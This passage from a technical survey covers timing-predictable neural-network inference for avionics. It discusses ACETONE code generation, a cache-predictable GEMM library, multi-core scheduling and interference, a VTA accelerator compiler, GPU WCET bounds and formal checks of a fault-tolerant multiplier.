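De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues reported that this halved the measured execution time on average, apparently compared with ACETONE's direct convolution. However, it uses more memory, because the nine pixels become 16 entries, with the middle pixel stored four times. Larger kernels repeat pixels more. ACETONE therefore offers an "indirect" variant, which looks up where each pixel is stored instead of copying it. ONERA's *ACETONE* repository lets the user choose between the six loops, the standard GEMM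 and the indirect one, and choose which matrices to transpose, so an engineer can give up some speed if the aircraft computer is short of memory.

### A matrix library with countable cache misses

A plain matrix multiplication still wastes time waiting for memory. Processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. On a cache miss, when the data isn't there, the processor has to fetch it from slower memory. A worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis that can't predict which accesses will miss has to assume that many do, which makes its bound loose.

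High-performance libraries reduce cache misses by cutting the matrices into blocks small enough to fit in the cache. They copy each block into a buffer in the order the processor will need it (packing), then multiply block by block. In *A predictable SIMD library for GEMM routines*, De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2024) rewrote this method for avionics. SIMD instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once (four 32-bit floats on the Cortex-A15).

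Since the compiler's optimiser was off, the researchers optimised the code by hand. They forced frequently used variables into registers in the C code and wrote the vector instructions in short blocks of assembly, so a reviewer can see every optimisation in the source. The library took up to 99 percent less time than unoptimised code. The average reported in the 2023 talk was 98 percent for the vectorised version, which would make it about 50 times faster. Vector instructions that handle four numbers at a time can't account for all of that speedup, so much of it must come from better use of registers and caches. However, the assembly is specific to one family of processors.

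To make the misses countable, the researchers set rules for where the matrices lie in memory. The Cortex-A15's first-level data cache moves data in lines of 64 bytes, or 16 floats. It has 256 sets with room for two lines each, and a line's address determines its set. The rules for packing the second matrix, B, include these:

- B and the buffer start at the beginning of a cache line.
- Each row of B takes up an odd number of whole lines, with padding added if necessary.
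- The program copies B in slices 256 rows high, one row for each set.

The odd number matters because packing goes down the matrix one narrow strip at a time. If each row takes up 16 lines, moving down one row moves 16 sets along, and after 16 rows the program is back at the set where it started. All 256 rows therefore map to just 16 sets, which have room for only 32 lines, so the cache discards lines that the next strip will need. Padding each row to 17 lines spreads the 256 rows over 256 different sets. Each line of B then stays in the cache until the program has finished with it, and the set still has space for the buffer. The number of misses equals the number of lines, which is the lowest possible.

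For packing, the formulas overestimated first-level cache misses by at most 0.03 percent. For the routine that performs the multiplication, the overestimate averaged 5 percent and reached 13 percent with certain small blocks. For packing B alone, choosing the block sizes by these rules reduced misses by up to 60 percent compared with untuned sizes. De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues reported that predictability reduced performance by an average of 2.54 percent. That loss is very small if the comparison is, as it presumably is, with the same algorithm tuned only for speed. In *Analytical Modeling is Enough for High Performance BLIS*, Low, Igual and colleagues had already shown how to calculate good block sizes for that speed-tuned version.

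The formulas do not give a WCET. They cover only the first-level cache, and the second-level cache on this processor replaces lines at random, so its misses cannot be counted exactly in the same way. The researchers intend a WCET analyser to take the miss counts as input, but OTAWA would still need a model of the Cortex-A15. The faster routines can also add the products in a different order from the simple loops, so engineers who switch to them have to check the outputs against the error margin again.

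### Choosing a generator

ACETONE was about as accurate as onnx2c, the other open-source generator in the helicopter experiments of Valot and colleagues, and neither supported LSTM layers in 2025. ACETONE's developers designed its generated code for WCET analysis and have tried it with OTAWA, which seems a good reason to prefer ACETONE for a small feed-forward network on a simple processor.

Under DO-178C, a team can skip checking a tool's output only if the tool is qualified, meaning its makers developed and tested it to a standard that depends on what the tool does and how critical the software is. Qualifying a code generator takes a lot of work, and ONERA distributes ACETONE as an open-source research tool without qualification evidence. Engineers who use it have to verify the generated C much as they would handwritten code. The simple templates make the code easier to review, and ACETONE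 includes a command that compares the program's outputs with those of Keras on a set of test inputs.

SCADE has the opposite strengths. Its vendor, Ansys, offers a qualified C generator, so engineers can rely on the step from design to code. But the qualification doesn't cover mistakes in a design that engineers build by hand, as Valot and colleagues did for the LSTM weight estimator. Someone still has to check the design against the ONNX description, which gets harder as networks grow.

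AIDGE, a French open-source platform, has a wider scope than ACETONE. It can import or train a network, then generate optimised code for a chosen processor. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* (Perotto, Pires and colleagues, including Pagetti, 2024) presents it as a transparent and traceable alternative to opaque commercial tools. AIDGE may suit teams that want one tool for several kinds of hardware, but they would have to show that its optimised code can be traced and timed as well as ACETONE's plain loops.

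## Running a network on several cores or on an accelerator

When one core is too slow even with fast matrix routines, a designer can spread the network over several cores of an ordinary processor or move the heavy arithmetic to an accelerator, hardware built for such work. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues chose several cores. They argue that the aeronautical industry is already moving to multi-core processors and is not yet ready to embed dedicated accelerators, so using several cores is the quicker solution for small and medium-sized networks.

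However, the source they cite for this, *Methodology for Formal Verification of Hardware Safety Strategies Using SMT* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), states that general-purpose multi-core processors are no longer adequate for high-performance applications and that accelerators are required. Pagetti co-authored both papers. The two positions are compatible if modest networks run on several cores now and large vision networks run on accelerators later.

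### From layers to a fixed schedule

The multi-core version of ACETONE treats the network as a graph. Each layer is a node, labelled with its WCET on one core. An edge connects two layers when one needs the other's output, and is labelled with the time the transfer takes if the two layers run on different cores. The researchers assume identical cores that all reach a shared memory at the same speed, so the labels do not depend on which cores are involved.

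ACETONE sets, before flight, which core runs each layer and when. A layer starts once all its inputs have arrived, then runs without interruption. Two cores may both compute the same layer if that is quicker than sending the result from one to the other. The aim is to finish the network as early as possible, but this scheduling problem is NP-complete, so no known method finds the best schedule quickly for every network.

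The group first tried a constraint solver. An earlier formulation of the problem had a variable for every possible transfer between every pair of cores and yielded no schedule within the one-hour limit. The group removed those variables and kept only each layer's start time, finish time and whether it runs on a given core. The solver then found at least one schedule for every random graph of 20 or 50 nodes.

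The alternatives are two heuristics from the 1980s, which both place the most urgent layers first. The Insertion Scheduling Heuristic (ISH) fills the gaps where a core would sit idle waiting for data with short layers that are ready to run. The Duplication Scheduling Heuristic (DSH) tries to remove the wait by computing the same layer on more than one core. Suppose layer A takes one unit of time on core 1, and layer B on core 2 needs its result, which takes another unit to arrive. B can start at time 2, or at time 1 if core 2 also computes A.

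For 50-node graphs, the solver took at least 54 minutes on average and often reached the time limit. DSH took up to about two minutes per graph, and ISH was faster, though its schedules were never better than those of DSH. The solver found better schedules than DSH on few cores, but the two did about equally well on many. Aircraft rarely use more than four cores at once, and engineers compute the schedule only once, so an hour of computing seems acceptable. Graph size is the bigger obstacle. The researchers describe their formulation as efficient up to several hundred nodes, but in their tests an hour was too short for graphs of 100. They suggest starting the solver from a DSH schedule.

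### Passing data between cores

ACETONE generates one inference function per core and inserts write and read steps wherever data has to cross. Each ordered pair of cores has its own buffer in shared memory and a flag, which is a counter that starts at 0:

1. The sending core waits until the flag shows that the buffer is free, copies its data in and raises the flag to 1.
2. The receiving core waits for the 1, copies the data into its own variables and raises the flag to 2.
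3. The next write through that buffer waits for the 2, so it can't overwrite data that nobody has read.

Each ordered pair of cores needs two extra variables, so *m* cores need 2*m*(*m* − 1). That is 24 for four cores, which a reviewer can check, and 760 for twenty. Sharing one buffer among all the transfers between two cores saves memory, but a sender may have to wait for a slow receiver.

The C code for each layer does not change, so it is as traceable as before. Each layer also performs its additions in the same order, so the outputs should match those of the single-core version exactly.

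### The GoogLeNet example

The group tested the method on the GoogLeNet-style network from its single-core experiments. The network has two large consecutive convolutions, followed by two "Inception" modules with four independent branches each. DSH scheduled it on four cores. The researchers added up the layer bounds on each core and, wherever cores exchanged data, continued from the slowest core's total. Since OTAWA cannot model the Keystone II, the bounds are again for the lpc2138.

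| | Computed bound, lpc2138 (billion cycles) | Measured, Keystone II (billion cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, one core | 29.0 | 2.42 |
| Whole network, four cores | 26.8 | 2.22 |
| Inception part, one core | 4.81 | 0.272 |
| Inception part, four cores | 2.60 | 0.186 |

The bound falls by 46 percent for the Inception part but only 8 percent overall. The two large convolutions take 8.16 and 15.9 billion cycles, together 83 percent of the single-core bound. The second needs the output of the first, and ACETONE does not split a layer between cores. In the schedule, all four cores compute both convolutions in full, which avoids transfers but saves no time. Even if everything else took no time, the bound could fall by at most 17 percent.

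The true limit is lower, because the bounds along the longest chain of dependent layers add up to 26.8 billion cycles, the same as the four-core bound. DSH therefore found essentially the best schedule for this graph, and neither a better scheduler nor more cores would help.

A larger gain requires splitting the convolutions themselves, for example by giving each core a quarter of the kernels. An even split would lower the bound to about 9 billion cycles, not counting transfers. With ACETONE, the user has to restructure the network this way beforehand, as Gauffriau and colleagues did with LeNet-5 when they extended NNEF to parallel execution.

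The measured gains are 8 percent overall and 31 percent for the Inception part, but the overall figure is inconsistent with the layer times. On four cores, the two large convolutions and the Inception part alone take 2.32 billion cycles, more than the reported total of 2.22 billion. The layer times suggest a total of about 2.34 billion cycles and an overall gain of 3 to 4 percent.

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues attribute the gap between 46 and 31 percent to cores waiting for a free buffer, but this can explain only a small part of it. In the single-core measurements, the longest chain of layers in the Inception part takes 0.180 billion cycles, so no schedule that assigns whole layers to cores would have gained more than about 34 percent on this chip.

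### Interference

Cores that share a memory can slow each other down. If two request data at the same moment, one has to wait. This delay, called interference, can occur even when the programs on the two cores exchange no data.

The European guidance on the subject is EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the American counterpart is the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). The European text applies when at least two cores are active and the processor hosts any software of level A, B or C. It assumes that software stays on the core it was given at start-up, which suits ACETONE's fixed schedules. Two of its objectives bear directly on timing:

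- Applicants identify the interference channels, such as shared memory, caches and the interconnect between cores, and verify that their chosen means of mitigation works.
- They verify that the combined demand for these resources stays within what the processor can supply when all the software is running, including in the worst case.

If nothing on the processor is above level C, and the safety analysis does not require strict separation between programs, applicants may skip the interference analysis, but they then have less freedom in how they verify the software. Since the draft ED-324 stops at level C, some neural networks could use this option, but not those that share a processor with level A software.

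Aït-Aïssa and colleagues leave the analysis of interference out of scope and assume a margin on every WCET, but they do not give the margin's size or show how to derive it. The 26.8 billion cycles are therefore a bound only if the margin covers the worst interference, which nobody has shown. The lpc2138 is a single-core chip, so OTAWA's model of it contains no interference.

The size of the interference margin matters because using four cores gains so little. If interference adds more than about 8 percent to the four-core bound, one core alone has the better guarantee. On the Keystone II, most layers barely slowed down, including the two large convolutions, but one convolution in the first Inception module took 21 percent longer and the input layer took 3.4 times as long. These figures come from ten runs, which may well have missed the worst case. Applying the same percentage margin to every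 layer would also suit some layers badly.

### A compiler for an open accelerator

The group's accelerator work uses the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), an open-source design for FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. FPGAs are already common in avionics, and the open design lets engineers inspect the hardware, which commercial accelerators rarely allow. The VTA originally depended on the machine learning compiler TVM. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues replaced TVM because it applies so many transformations that its output is hard to trace back to the network. The TVM project had also deprecated the VTA.

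The VTA works beside a CPU. It copies data from main memory into small buffers on the chip, multiplies matrices in blocks of 16 by 16, applies simple operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and writes the results back. The new compiler turns each convolution into a matrix multiplication, pads the matrices with zeros to a multiple of 16, cuts them into blocks and generates the instructions. For the first layer of LeNet-5, a 32-by-32 image becomes a matrix of 784 rows and 25 columns, which the compiler pads to 32 columns and cuts into 98 blocks. The compiler saves the output of each step, so a reviewer can follow how the network is turned into a binary.

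The arithmetic uses whole numbers. Adding them involves no rounding, so the compiler can process the blocks in any order without changing the result.

In simulation, LeNet-5 took 6,358 cycles, or 9.8 microseconds at an assumed 650 MHz. The matrix multiplications took 2,972 of those cycles, at almost 256 multiply-adds per cycle. The researchers estimate that a CPU doing 16 multiply-adds per cycle would need at least 47,552 cycles for the same multiplications. The simulation leaves out moving data to and from main memory, and the researchers connected the layers by hand.

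In *Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2026) automated that step and compiled a complete object detector. Of its 146 operators, 108 run on the VTA, and the other 38 run on the CPU because they need floating-point arithmetic. Many of the detector's matrices are too large for the on-chip buffers, so the compiler splits them using one of four strategies. The total ranges from 6.3 to 10.8 million instructions depending on the strategy, and the best strategy depends on the shape of the matrices. In one test, the same strategy needed 10,309 instructions for a wide matrix and 143,365 for a tall one, although both required the same amount of arithmetic.

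The researchers ran ten random inputs through a simulator and compared the outputs with those of ONNX Runtime, the usual program for running ONNX models. Up to 35 percent of the values differed, mostly by 1. They traced the differences to optimisations in ONNX Runtime that depart from ONNX's mathematical definition of convolution. The simulator's outputs matched those of a reference they wrote from that definition, bit for bit. So the compiler follows the specification, but a team that verified its trained model in ONNX Runtime would still need to show that the differences are harmless.

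Memory use is a serious problem for now. The biases grow from 33 KiB to 297 MiB because the compiler stores a separate copy for every position in the image. The instructions take another 93 MiB. The compiled detector is about 70 times the size of the original model. Copying the biases at run time would remove most of the added size.

There are no timing results for the detector, because the simulator checks only the detector's outputs and the number of instructions is a poor guide to running time. The group plans to put the VTA on a real FPGA next. Interference will matter there too, because the VTA shares main memory with its CPU. AMC 20-193 exempts some co-processors, but only if they share no memory with the other cores, so the exemption does not cover the VTA.

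### Bounding the time of a GPU program

Graphics processors (GPUs) are harder to analyse, partly because their makers disclose little about how they work. In *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block with a Multi-Phase Representation*, Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange (2025) call static timing guarantees for GPUs an open problem. A GPU runs a program as many parallel threads, grouped into blocks. Each block is divided into "warps", usually of 32 threads, and the threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. When one warp waits for a result, the GPU switches to another.

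The IRIT team has worked on separate parts of the problem. Jeanmougin, Sotin and colleagues (2023), in *Warp-Level CFG Construction for GPU Kernel WCET Analysis*, derived the possible paths of a warp from Nvidia machine code. Crouzet, Carle and Rochange (2024), in *Coordinating the fetch and issue warp schedulers to increase the timing predictability*, modified an open-source GPU to make warps run in a predictable order, with little loss of speed.

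The 2025 paper bounds how long one block takes to run. It divides each warp's execution into busy phases, when the warp starts instructions, and idle phases, when it waits. The bound is roughly the time one warp takes alone plus the busy phases of all the others. For example, two warps that each alternate ten times between one busy cycle and one idle cycle can finish in about 21 cycles, but the bound is 20 + 10 = 30 because it doesn't account for work done while another warp waits.

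Across 583 runs of benchmark programs, the bound exceeded the simulated time by 12 percent on average with a realistic memory delay and one common scheduling policy. For an optimised matrix multiplication, the excess was 8.5 percent with 32 warps and 40 percent with four.

These figures depend on a simplified GPU. Jeanmougin and colleagues removed the data cache and assumed that memory requests never delay one another. In their tests, the memory assumptions alone made the simulated programs 2.3 times faster on average. They also took each program's path from a simulation, so the bound does not cover other paths. Before the bound could support certification, they would need to add memory delays, path analysis and the effects of several blocks running together.

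### Computing correctly after a hardware fault

A circuit can also fail permanently in flight. In their 2024 paper, Faure-Gignoux and colleagues studied a unit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers using four 8-bit multipliers. It splits each number into a high and a low half, so that *a* = 2⁸*a*ₕ + *a*ₗ and *b* = 2⁸*b*ₕ + *b*ₗ, and computes

*ab* = 2¹⁶*a*ₕ*b*ₕ + 2⁸(*a*ₕ*b*ₗ + *a*ₗ*b*ₕ) + *a*ₗ*b*ₗ.

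Each multiplier handles one of the four products. If a multiplier fails, the unit switches it off, swaps the halves of *a* and sends the missing product through a working multiplier. The calculation then takes three cycles instead of two.

The researchers described the unit, the faults and the correct result as logical formulas, then used the solver Z3 to search for an input and a single failed multiplier that would together give a wrong answer. Z3 proved in 50 minutes that no such combination exists. The proof assumes that the host processor has already detected the fault and identified the broken multiplier. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not scale, so they cannot yet apply it to a whole accelerator such as the VTA.

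The only source on how such failures affect a whole network is ANITI's description of Faure-Gignoux's thesis project, which runs from 2023 to 2026 and covers the robustness of neural networks to avionic equipment failures.
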